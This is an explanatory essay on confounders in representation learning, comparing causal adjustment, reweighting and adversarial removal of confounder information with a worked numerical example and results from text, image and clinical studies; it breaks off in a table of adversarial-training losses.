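# Handling a measured confounder in representation learning: adversarial removal, causal adjustment and accuracy on shifted data

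## Why a measured confounder can make a predictor fail on new data

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label, Y, from an input, X, by fitting examples that include both. It might use a chest X-ray to predict a diagnosis, or a person's posts to predict whether they smoke. A neural network first computes a vector of features from X, called the representation (R), and then predicts Y from R. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both stages to minimise the average error on the training examples. The network can use any feature that lowers this error, including one whose only connection to the label is that the two occurred together in the data.

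Input features and labels often occur together because of a third variable, such as the patient's age, the hospital that took the image or the writer's gender. A measured confounder (Z) is a recorded variable that influences the input (X) and is statistically associated with the label (Y). The association may exist because Z causes Y, because Z and Y share a cause, or because of how the sample was selected. Some authors use the term only for a common cause of X and Y. The broader definition suits prediction better, since biased sample selection can harm a predictor in the same way as a real common cause.

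Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, describe a classifier that uses a Twitter user's posts to predict whether they smoke. If, through some quirk of data collection, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, then words that women use more than men predict smoking, and the classifier gives them large positive weights. These weights help as long as new users follow the same pattern. But if only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, and still 50% of the men, the same weights push predictions for women towards smoking even though most of them do not smoke.

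Those percentages are hypothetical, but the task is real. For an earlier paper, *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) assembled 4,084 Twitter users, labelled them as smokers or non-smokers, inferred gender from their names, and drew training and test samples with different correlations between smoking and gender. Smoking was hard to predict from tweets. The best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.9 for distinguishing New Yorkers from Angelenos. When the text only weakly indicates the label, a strong signal from the confounder has more influence on the predictions, as the arithmetic below shows.

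Confounding shift is a change between training and use in how the label depends on the confounder, P(Y|Z). In the smoking illustration, P(smoker | woman) drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Such a shift can lower out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data distributed differently from the training data. If half the users are women, the illustration also moves the overall share of smokers from 70% to 30%, which could hurt even a predictor that ignored gender. Experimenters usually prevent this by holding P(Y) and P(Z) fixed and changing only the relationship between Y and Z.

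Such shifts also occur naturally. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the correlation between party and government went from 1 to −1, and phrases typical of ministers went from indicating a Liberal to indicating a Conservative. Most drift is smaller. When they predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, with the topic of healthcare as the confounder, the correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4 between the training period in late 2013 and later months. The F1 score of a plain logistic regression still fell from 0.785 where there was no drift to 0.64 where the drift was largest.

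In medicine, the cause may be a change in how a site collects its records. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that first contributes notes selected because they mention substance abuse, and later contributes its ordinary clinical notes. A model that has learned to associate the hospital's style with substance abuse will keep predicting it from that style in the later notes.

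### The two causal graphs

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. Two graphs cover most of the cases here, and they differ in the direction of the arrow between input and label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced this distinction for prediction problems. In its example of the less intuitive direction, a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image of the handwritten digit, so the label causes the input.

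In the causal graph for a causal-direction task, Z affects X and X affects Y. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Readers vote based on the text (X), so the text causes the label (Y), while the reviewer's sentiment (Z) affects the text. In an anti-causal task, Y and Z both affect X. For example, a film reviewer writes the text to explain the star rating (Y), and the film's genre (Z) also affects the wording. Both tasks take review text as input, so choosing the right graph requires knowing how the data came about, not just what type of data it is. The smoking classifier is anti-causal, since people who smoke post about smoking.

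Both graphs also have a dashed line between Y and Z, which represents an association that does not run through the text. A common cause can produce this association. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and more likely to vote reviews helpful. Selection can also produce it. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films reach that number only when they are excellent, then genre and rating are associated in the dataset even if they are not associated among all films. A confounding shift changes the association between Y and Z that the dashed line represents, but not the relationships that the arrows represent.

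A model can fail on new data whether the label is a cause or an effect of the input. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model on Amazon reviews in which the label matched the sentiment only 30% of the time, then tested it on samples with other rates of agreement. With ordinary training, accuracy fell steeply as the rate rose, both for an anti-causal label (whether the product was classed as clothing) and for a causal-direction label (helpfulness). For helpfulness, accuracy was worse than guessing once label and sentiment agreed 80% of the time.

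A representation R can be free of the confounder Z in two senses. Marginal independence, written R ⟂ Z, means that R has the same distribution for every value of Z, so knowing R doesn't help predict Z. Conditional independence, written R ⟂ Z | Y, requires this only among examples with the same label Y.

Suppose a feature records whether a user mentions cigarettes, and that it depends only on whether the user smokes. Women and men then mention cigarettes equally often among smokers, and equally often among non-smokers, so the feature is independent of gender given smoking status. But in the skewed training data, a larger share of women than men smoke, so a larger share of women mention cigarettes. The feature is therefore correlated with gender and fails marginal independence, even though it is the kind of feature one would want for predicting smoking.

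Conversely, two unrelated causes of a common effect, called a collider in causal inference, become associated among cases with the same effect. Veitch and colleagues imagine that Adam Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds. Among reviews that mention Sandler, genre then predicts the rating, even if it does not in general. So neither kind of independence implies the other.

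### A running example

A small numerical example shows this exactly. The label Y and the confounder Z each take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The input has two binary features. Feature A depends only on Y and equals it with probability 0.8. Feature B depends only on Z and equals it with probability 0.95. Y equals Z with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the reversed test. Since Y causes A and Z causes B, the task is anti-causal, and only the link between Y and Z changes.

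B knows nothing of Y directly, but it is a good stand-in in training. It agrees with Y either when B gets Z right and Z equals Y, or when B gets Z wrong and Z differs from Y:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

In the reversed test the same sum gives 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14.

When the two features disagree, the best classifier for the training data follows B. For example, if A is 1 and B is 0, A favours Y = 1 by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, while B favours Y = 0 by 0.86 to 0.14, or about 6.1 to 1. The features are independent given Y, so dividing the odds gives a probability of about 61% that Y is 0. When A and B agree, they predict the same label, so the best classifier always outputs B and ignores A. It scores 86% in training and 14% in the reversed test, where random guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only A would score 80% in both.

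| How often | Training | Reversed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y equals Z | 90% | 10% |
| A equals Y | 80% | 80% |
| B equals Y | 86% | 14% |
| B equals Z | 95% | 95% |
| A equals Z | 74% | 26% |

The last row illustrates the earlier point about cigarettes. A is conditionally independent of Z given Y, but it still matches Z 74% of the time in training because both are correlated with Y.

A classifier that follows B is right on 95% of the examples where Y equals Z and on 5% of the others, in both the training and test data. Its overall accuracy changes only because the share of examples where Y equals Z changes. If that share is q, the accuracy is 0.05 + 0.9q, which exceeds A's 80% only when q is above five-sixths, or about 83%.

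That threshold affects whether one should do anything about a confounder. *Feature salience* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining model predictions, argues that relying on a confounder is not a fault in itself. If biology fixes the confounder's effects on both a scan and a disease, a model that uses the link may still work well on new populations. In the running example, someone sure that q would never fall below 0.85 should follow B for the extra accuracy, but the training data contain no information about how far q will move.

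The reversed test also shows why a shift is hard to diagnose from X and Y alone. When A is 1 and B is 0, the probability that Y is 1 goes from 39% in training to 96% in the test. The mechanism linking input and label appears to have changed, even though Y still produces A and Z still produces B as before. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, warn that a change in P(Y|X) can come from a changed mechanism, from a confounder or from selection, and that each calls for a different remedy. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there record the same patient differently. Recalibrating the measurements would fix this failure, but reweighting the data would not.

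Results from trained networks roughly match the arithmetic. The best-known test is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and colour plays the role of B. According to *Fishr* (2021), which uses the same set-up, the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Green goes with the label 5–9 in 90% of cases in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and 10% in the test data. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data.

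Colored MNIST is a toy dataset designed to produce this failure, but Tan and colleagues report it on real text too. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, on clinical notes and online posts, sampled so that positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and then reversed the ratio. On all three of their multi-source datasets, accuracy in the worst-performing group was lower after the reversal at every point of training. Even choosing the stopping point using the reversed data, which is impossible in practice, did not close the gap. Accuracy fell almost linearly with their logarithmic measure of the link between source and label (R² between 0.86 and 0.97).

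### Three responses, and whether Z is known at prediction time

There are three main ways to handle a measured confounder Z. Removal trains or edits the representation R until Z can no longer be predicted from it, often using an adversary, a second model trained to predict Z from R. Adjustment, which comes from causal inference, either estimates the label Y from the input X and Z together and then averages over the values of Z, or reweights the training examples so that Y and Z become independent. The third approach keeps the confounder's information and models how the relation between input and label varies with it. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) favours this approach for unmeasured confounders.

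Which of these is possible depends on whether Z is available at prediction time. Landeiro and Culotta, and Tan and colleagues, assume that the investigator knows each user's gender, or each note's source, only in the training data. The deployed model receives only X, so Z can affect its predictions only through traces such as B.

In other settings, Z is known for every new case, as when each scan is labelled with its hospital. A model can then take Z as an input and estimate P(Y|X,Z), but this does not solve the problem. In the running example, B adds nothing once Z is known, and Z is stronger evidence about Y (9 to 1) than A is (4 to 1), so the best classifier on the training data follows Z. It scores 90% in training but 10% in the reversed test, which is worse than without Z. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) warns more generally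 that a model of P(Y|X,Z) can still fail when that relation changes or when Z is measured with error.

Knowing Z makes it possible to correct a predictor when the relationship between Z and Y changes. Someone who learns that Y now equals Z only 10% of the time can predict the opposite of Z and be right 90% of the time, well above the accuracy of A alone. A small labelled sample from the new setting would reveal the change. Unlabelled inputs with their Z values might too, provided that A is as reliable as before, because the rate at which A matches Z would fall from 74% to 26%.

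## The case for adjusting for the confounder

Epidemiologists and social scientists dealt with confounders long before machine learning researchers did, because they wanted to identify causes. Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise are healthier. Some of the difference may come from age, which affects both exercise and health. The usual remedy is to compare people of the same age, then average the results over the ages in the population. Adjustment applies the same remedy to a classifier.

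### The backdoor criterion

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), sets out when this remedy works. In his notation, P(y|do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if someone intervened and set X to x. It can differ from P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where X happened to equal x. The difference comes from backdoor paths, which are routes between X and Y in the causal graph that have an arrow pointing into X. The simplest is X ← Z → Y. A set of variables meets the backdoor criterion under two conditions:

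- X does not cause any variable in the set, directly or indirectly.
- The set blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

Holding Z fixed blocks the path X ← Z → Y, because Z cannot make X and Y vary together among cases that all have the same Z. If Z meets the criterion, then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

The adjusted estimate is the probability of y given x within each group defined by Z, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size.

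Ordinary prediction averages over the same groups but weights each one by its probability given the input: P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x). If a user's words suggest that the user is a woman, the prediction moves towards the rate among women. The backdoor formula uses the same group weights for every input, so the input can't influence the prediction by revealing Z.

Whether Z meets the criterion depends on the graph, and no estimation technique makes up for a wrong graph. Pearl makes this point about propensity scores, which are popular for matching or weighting cases by their estimated chance of receiving a treatment. They estimate the right-hand side of the formula efficiently, but they do not remove the bias if Z fails the criterion. Adjusting for every recorded variable isn't a safe default either, since adjusting for some variables increases the bias.

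Landeiro and Culotta use linear regression to show where the bias comes from. They suppose that the true relationship is y = β0 + β1x + β2z + ε, where ε is noise, and that an analyst leaves out the confounder z. If z varies with x as z = δ0 + δ1x + τ, where τ is also noise, then substituting for z gives x a coefficient of β1 + β2δ1 instead of β1. The extra term is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of how strongly the confounder predicts the label (β2) and how strongly it varies with the input (δ1), so it is zero if either is zero.

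In the running example, feature B matches Z 95% of the time, and Y equals Z in 90% of the training data and 10% of the reversed test. A linear regression of Y on both B and Z gives B a coefficient of 0 and Z a coefficient of 0.8, because the share of examples with Y = 1 rises from 10% to 90% as Z goes from 0 to 1. If Z is left out, B's coefficient is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, where 0.9 is the coefficient from regressing Z on B, and all of it is omitted-variable bias. In the reversed test, Z's coefficient is −0.8, so the best-fitting coefficient for B alone would be −0.72.

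### Turning the formula into a classifier

Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), built a classifier from the formula, for the case where the investigator knows Z in the training data but not for new cases. It takes three steps:

1. Add Z to the input features and fit a classifier to estimate P(y|x,z). They used logistic regression, but any classifier that outputs probabilities would do.
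2. Estimate P(z) by counting how often each value of Z occurs in the training data.
3. For a new case, compute P(y|x,z) once for each possible value of Z, and average the results using P(z).

To predict whether a Twitter user smokes, for example, one computes the probability as if the user were a woman, then as if the user were a man, and averages the two. Landeiro and Culotta wanted predictions that stay accurate when P(Y|Z) changes. They do not claim that this average is a causal effect and remark that it would be strange to say that using a word causes a person to have a label.

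The first step gives the model Z as an input so that it relies more on Z during training. The Z features account for the part of the label that Z predicts, which leaves less to be explained by words that merely stand in for Z. The averaging step then gives every new case the same mixture of Z values. With logistic regression, the averaged probability rises whenever the weighted sum of the words rises, so averaging affects only where the cut-off between the two labels falls. The robustness therefore has to come from the word weights learned in the first step.

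That is hard to achieve with two extra features among thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression includes an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the training error and so favours many small weights over a few large ones. If a hundred words each weakly indicate gender, spreading gender's effect over them incurs a smaller penalty than giving the two Z features large weights.

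Their solution was to replace the 1 in the Z features with a larger value, v. By default, one feature equals 1 when Z = 1 and the other equals 1 when Z = 0. With v = 10, a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as a weight of 3 did before, but incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Most of gender's effect can now shift to the Z features with little penalty, and the weights of gendered words shrink.

An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose k words each appear exactly when Z = 1. The weights with the smallest sum of squares leave a share k/(k + 2v²) of Z's effect with the words. For 100 such words and v = 1, the share is 98%, so adjustment does almost nothing. With v = 10 it is 33%, and with v = 100 about 0.5%. (Real words match gender less exactly than the Z features do, so the Z features should do better than this.)

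This shrinking is called weight undertraining. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, treat it as a fault because a few highly indicative features keep the weights of many weaker ones too small, so the model does badly when new data lack the strong features. Landeiro and Culotta produce it deliberately because they intend to average out the strong feature.

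Adjustment changed the fitted weights as one would hope in Landeiro and Culotta's 2018 paper, where the task was to tell New Yorkers from Angelenos using training data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. With v = 10, the weights of words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank slightly, while those of "makeup", "leggings" and "bestie" shrank almost to zero. Adjustment also corrected the signs of some weights. Some words were associated with one city in the pooled data but with the other among men and among women separately, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. As the bias in the training data became extreme, the share of such words grew quickly under the other methods but stayed roughly constant with v = 10.

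### The running example, adjusted

Among training examples with Z = 1, Y = 1 is nine times as common as Y = 0. Observing A = 1 multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by 4, which makes them 36 to 1, a probability of 36/37. Among examples with Z = 0, the odds given A = 1 are 1/9 × 4, or 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13. Neither calculation uses B, because B adds no information about Y once Z is fixed. The two probabilities get equal weight because Z takes each value half the time.

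| | P(Y = 1) if Z = 1 | P(Y = 1) if Z = 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | 36/37 ≈ 0.97 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 0.64 |
| A = 0 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 1/37 ≈ 0.03 | 0.36 |

The adjusted classifier follows A and scores 80% in both training and the reversed test. The ordinarily trained classifier scored 86% in training and 14% in the reversed test, so adjustment lowers accuracy by 6 points if nothing changes and raises it by 66 points if the link reverses.

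Ordinary prediction uses the same four probabilities, and B affects the prediction only through their weights. When A is 1 and B is 0, B makes Z = 0 likely, leaving only a 13% chance that Z is 1. Weighting 0.97 by 0.13 and 0.31 by 0.87 gives about 0.39, the training probability from the first section, which favours Y = 0.

### Reweighting, subsampling and matching

One can also adjust the data and leave the classifier alone. Reweighting gives each training example the weight

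P(y) P(z) / P(y,z)

which makes Y and Z independent in the weighted data without changing how common each is. In the running example, each example with Y equal to Z gets a weight of 5/9 and each of the others gets 5. B then matches Y half the time and is useless, so a classifier trained on the weighted data follows A. When A is 1, it gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.80.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give a reason to train for this population. They assume that the label causes the input, and that the label's contribution to the input can be fully recovered from it, separately from the confounder's. The best predictor in the unconfounded population then uses only the label's contribution. Its error rate stays the same when the link between Y and Z changes, provided P(Y) does not, and no other predictor with this property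 has a lower error rate. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses the weight P(y)/P(y|z), which is the same quantity written differently, and also considers generating new data in which Y and Z are independent.

Subsampling produces a similar population by discarding examples until every combination of Y and Z is equally common, and upsampling does it by repeating examples from the rarer combinations. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, stress that the combinations must be balanced. Balancing only the labels or only the groups does not make Y and Z independent. In the running example, Y and Z are each already split 50–50, so balancing either alone would change nothing.

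Matching comes from studies of treatment effects. Landeiro and Culotta's version pairs each training example with one that has the same Z but a different Y, such as a positive review of a horror film with a negative one. The classifier learns to tell which member of the pair has which label, and features that reflect only Z don't help it do this.

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was below 5, and it was correlated with the colour of a band of red or blue noise at the top of each image. Networks trained on the confounded data scored 93.7% on similarly confounded data, but 71.7% on data where colour and label were independent, with 38.0% in the worst group. Networks trained on balanced data scored 88.0% on the independent data and 83.6% in the worst group.

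Balancing did not always work so well. When Schrouff and colleagues added a second confounder, a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, and balanced only on colour, accuracy fell from 76.9% on the training distribution to 64.7% on data where neither confounder was correlated with the label. They also tested balancing on predicting which Amazon reviews readers find helpful, a causal-direction task because the text causes the label. The balanced model's accuracy was stable but low, at 57.4% on its own training distribution and 58.3% on unconfounded data. A model trained with only the labels balanced scored 65.8% on its training distribution, and the researchers took this as a sign that balancing may reduce accuracy in causal-direction tasks. But that model could still use the confounder on its training distribution, and on unconfounded data it scored 55.8%, lower than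 the balanced model.

### Why the two adjustments give different probabilities

In the running example, the backdoor sum gives 0.64 and reweighting gives 0.80, though both lead to the same decisions. The values differ because they correspond to different populations. The backdoor sum keeps P(y|x,z) as it was in training and makes the input independent of Z, while reweighting makes the label independent of Z.

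If the input causes the label, the backdoor sum gives what an experimenter would find by assigning inputs at random, since random assignment leaves P(y|x,z) unchanged. If the label causes the input, P(y|x,z) comes from Bayes' rule and includes the training link between Y and Z, which has odds of 9 to 1 in one group and 1 to 9 in the other. Without that link, both groups would have a probability of 0.80 when A is 1, or odds of 4. The link multiplies those odds by 9 in one group and divides them by 9 in the other, giving odds of 36 and 4/9, or probabilities of 0.97 and 0.31. The backdoor sum averages these probabilities, and the result is too low because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the link raises it less in the first group than it lowers it in the second.

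So 0.64 is neither the posterior of the unconfounded population nor a causal effect. When Y causes X, the arrow from Y to X is itself a backdoor path, which Z does not block. Intervening to set A to 1 would leave the probability that Y = 1 at 0.5. Landeiro and Culotta draw an arrow from text to label, so Z meets the backdoor criterion in their graph, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the true process may run the other way.

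In some tasks, the input does cause the label. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) argue in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* that in a typical image dataset, the pixels cause human annotators to label each picture as they do. On that view, the label is the annotator's judgement, and the adjustment formula can have its causal meaning. It's hard to see how the formula could have that meaning for a label such as whether someone smokes.

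The gap matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example as risk scores, and it can change decisions when the groups are less symmetrical. In the earlier training data, 90% of women and 50% of men smoke, with equal numbers of each. If a user's posts depend only on whether they smoke, and a non-smoker is 2.5 times as likely as a smoker to write them, the backdoor sum gives a 53% chance that this user smokes, while reweighting gives 48%.

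### Landeiro and Culotta's experiments

In their main test, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) predicted whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They collected 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender. They drew training and test samples from these users, varying the share of New Yorkers among men from 10% to 90% while keeping the overall shares of each city and gender fixed. They repeated every combination of training and test bias five times.

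Subsampling and adjustment with v = 10 did best when the correlation between city and gender differed by 0.6 or more between training and test. Both were about 20 points more accurate than plain logistic regression and matching. Adjustment with v = 1 was about 15 points less accurate than those two, which fits the idea that two features with small values have too little influence alongside thousands of word features. When the correlation didn't shift, adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

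They also tried predicting Y and Z jointly from the text and then summing over Z. This did worst, up to 30 points behind the best methods, and they suspect that it needs more data. More data would not have made it robust, because summing P(y,z|x) over z gives P(y|x), which ordinary training already estimates.

In the second controlled test, the task was to predict whether a film review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Adjustment was again the most robust to the shift, though the potential gain was smaller because only about 18% of the films were horror. Subsampling scored about ten points below the other methods. Few of the positive reviews were of horror films, so equalising the four combinations of sentiment and genre discarded most of the data. Over both tests, adjustment with v = 10 beat logistic regression at 19 levels of shift, lost at 8 and did not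 differ significantly at 5. It tended to lose where the test data resembled the training data.

The experimenters created these shifts, but a real one occurred between Canada's 36th and 39th Parliaments, when a change of government reversed the link between party and government. Landeiro and Culotta trained on the 36th, added members of the 39th to the training data a few at a time, and tested on other members of the 39th. With five new members, subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points, although if it kept strictly to equal numbers in each combination, it was learning from at most eight speakers. Adjustment overtook subsampling once 58 new members were available and finished about one point ahead. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after an extreme and sudden shift it may be best to discard most of the old data at first.

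The tweets from members of the US Congress are probably closer to what most users of a classifier would face. Landeiro and Culotta trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on periods up to August 2016, with no member in both samples. Adjustment did about as well as plain logistic regression when there was no drift, and its F1 score was about 8 points higher when the drift was largest. This gain is much smaller than the 20 points from the artificial reversals.

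The 2018 paper also gives a method for choosing v without data from the new setting. It draws many pairs of biased samples from the training data, fits the classifier with several values of v, and picks the value with the best average F1 after subtracting a penalty for how much F1 varies. On the Twitter task, this picks v = 10 by default, 5 if the user cares mostly about average accuracy, and 50 if they care mostly about stability.

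### When adjusting hurts, and when the record of Z is wrong

Adjustment made predictions slightly worse in one case. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while two confounders shifted at once. When the confounders were the location of the business (Scotland or Wisconsin) and whether it served food or drink, adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% and never lowered it by more than 2%. When they replaced location with the reviewer's gender, adjusting for the type of business still helped, by up to 20%, but adjustment did slightly worse than plain logistic regression when gender shifted.

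The omitted-variable formula may explain this result, since the bias is proportional to how strongly the text reflects the confounder. A classifier trained to guess gender from these reviews reached an F1 of only 0.64, so there was little bias to remove. Sentiment was also easy to predict, with an F1 of 0.95 when nothing shifted. Adding gender gave the model a feature that was correlated with the label in the training sample but of no use afterwards. Landeiro and Culotta suggest setting the strength of the adjustment for each confounder according to how well the text predicts it, though they didn't test this.

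Errors in Z are a more serious problem, and they are common in practice. Even in the Twitter data, gender was a guess from first names. In Landeiro and Culotta's 2017 paper, adjusting with the recorded gender raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the confounder's link to the label was weaker than in training. When they changed some of the recorded genders at random, the gain shrank quickly, and the standard deviation of F1, their measure of instability, rose from 0.028 with no added errors to 0.062 with 20% wrong.

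Errors in the record of Z weaken its measured correlation with Y, so the Z features get smaller weights and the words keep more of theirs. This effect is called attenuation bias. In the running example, the adjusted probability that Y = 1 when A is 1 and B is 0 is 0.64 if the record of Z is perfect. If 10% of the records are wrong, the probability falls to 0.504 because B contains information about Z that the record lacks. If 15% are wrong, it falls to 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the classifier goes back to following B and scores 14% in the reversed test.

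Reweighting tolerates more error in this example. When 15% of the records are wrong, Y still equals the true Z in about 80% of the weighted data. But B matches Y only 77% of the time, less often than A does, so the classifier still relies on A.

Landeiro and Culotta propose two corrections for when a classifier has to guess Z. One drops training examples where the guess is uncertain, which can discard a lot of data. The other estimates the true correlation between Y and Z from the error rate of the guesses, then changes guesses until the correlation in the data is close to that estimate. In some settings, the corrected classifier did about as well as one with the true Z.

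### Overlap

All these methods need overlap, meaning that each value of the confounder occurs with more than one label in the training data. Formally, Makar and colleagues require that any combination of Y and Z that would occur if the two were independent also occurs in training. Without overlap, the reweighting formula divides by zero. The backdoor sum can still return a number, but a useless one. If Y always equalled Z in the running example, P(Y = 1|x,z) would be 1 for Z = 1 and 0 for Z = 0, so the average would be 0.5 for every input.

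Thin overlap is nearly as bad. In the running example, the 10% of training examples where Y differs from Z carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 360 balanced ones, while subsampling would keep 200 examples. If Y equalled Z 99% of the time, those numbers would be about 40 and 20. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting alone gives unstable estimates, so they add a penalty on the representation.

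Overlap also gets harder to achieve as the confounder gets more detailed. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) notes that when an analyst must extract the confounder from text, a richer description captures more of the confounding but makes it less likely that every combination occurs. Tan and colleagues, whose later tests on clinical notes also favoured simple rebalancing, see the same difficulty with confounders that have hundreds of rare values, such as unusual comorbidities. The rarest value that matters limits how much of the data subsampling can keep. They consider the problem open for continuous confounders such as pollution levels.

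A medical study from October 2026 shows what can happen when overlap is mostly missing. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, tried to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from controls, using 159 measurements from a pressure-sensitive walkway. Their 133 participants came from three sites:

| Site | Parkinson's | Controls |
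| --- | --- | --- |
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

A model using the walking measurements to detect Parkinson's had an AUC of 0.882 on participants not used in training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random control, and guessing gives 0.5. A model given only the site scored 0.955, and adding the walking measurements to a model with site, age and sex did not improve its AUC. Among patients alone, the walking measurements also distinguished the JHOC site from the Seattle site with an AUC of 0.956.

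Sifat and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses within each site. This breaks any link between walking and disease in Seattle but changes nothing at the other two sites, each of which has only one diagnosis. The average AUC was still 0.867, compared with 0.908 when they used the true diagnoses.

Adjustment can do little with such data. The data include no patients at Bayview and no controls at JHOC, so weighting cannot balance those sites, and subsampling would have to drop both. A logistic regression with site as an input could produce a probability for a new patient at Bayview, but only by assuming that walking relates to the disease in the same way everywhere. Nearly all its evidence about that relationship would come from the 35 people in Seattle.

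On those 35 alone, the walking measurements scored 0.668 (95% interval 0.477 to 0.836). A model trained on the other two sites and tested in Seattle scored 0.576 (interval 0.375 to 0.770). Both intervals include 0.5, so we can't tell from these data whether the test is useful for Parkinson's. Sifat and colleagues advise anyone pooling data from several sites to tabulate diagnoses by site before choosing any features.

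## The case for removing the confounder's information

Adjustment changes the training data or averages a classifier's outputs, but the representation may still contain information about Z. In the idealised calculation for Landeiro and Culotta's classifier, for example, the words kept a third of Z's effect even with v = 10. Removal changes the representation, and the argument for it is that a predictor cannot use information its representation does not contain. If R has the same distribution for every value of Z, then so does anything computed from R, including the predictions of a classifier fitted to R later.

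Removal also suits networks that learn directly from images. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, explain why two older remedies, matching and regression, do not suit them. Matching discards examples, and image networks need many. Regression subtracts from each feature the part that Z predicts, which requires features fixed in advance, such as the volumes of brain regions. A network that learns from raw scans changes its features at every training step. This argument is weaker against reweighting, which needs no fixed features. Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiments also show that balancing can work for image networks.

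Like the adjusted classifiers, a model trained this way needs Z only during training. The part that removes Z uses only inputs and their Z values, so it can also use unlabelled examples, such as scans without a diagnosis.

### How adversarial training works

The usual method trains three networks together. An encoder computes R from X, a label predictor estimates Y from R, and an adversary estimates Z from R. Each training step goes as follows:

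1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of examples.
2. The label predictor estimates Y from them, and the adversary estimates Z.
3. The label predictor and the adversary each change their parameters to reduce their own error.
4. The encoder changes its parameters to reduce the label predictor's error and increase the adversary's.

If L_Y is the label predictor's loss (its average error) and L_Z is the adversary's, the objective is

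E = L_Y − λL_Z

The encoder and the label predictor minimise E, while the adversary maximises it by making L_Z small. The weight λ sets how much label accuracy the encoder gives up to hide Z. After training, the developer discards the adversary, so the finished model is no slower than one trained without it.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, show how to do this with standard software. Training normally works backwards from a loss, computing for each parameter the gradient, which is the direction of change that would increase the loss, and then moving the opposite way. With learning rate μ and encoder parameters θ, the encoder's update is

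θ ← θ − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ)

In an ordinary network with two outputs, the second minus sign here would be a plus. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary flips the sign. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. In the earlier *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), that number is −λ. With this layer, the same standard procedure can train all three networks at once.

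The running example shows what λ does. Suppose the encoder can only keep or drop each of the features A and B, and that the label predictor and the adversary predict as well as possible from the features it keeps. The table gives their losses in bits, where 0 means certain and correct and 1 is the loss from a coin flip. Training should select the row with the lowest objective.

| Features kept | L_Y | L_Z | E, λ = 0.25 | E, λ = 1 | E, λ = 2 |
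| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.445 | 0.252 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| B only | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.722 | 0.827 | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 |

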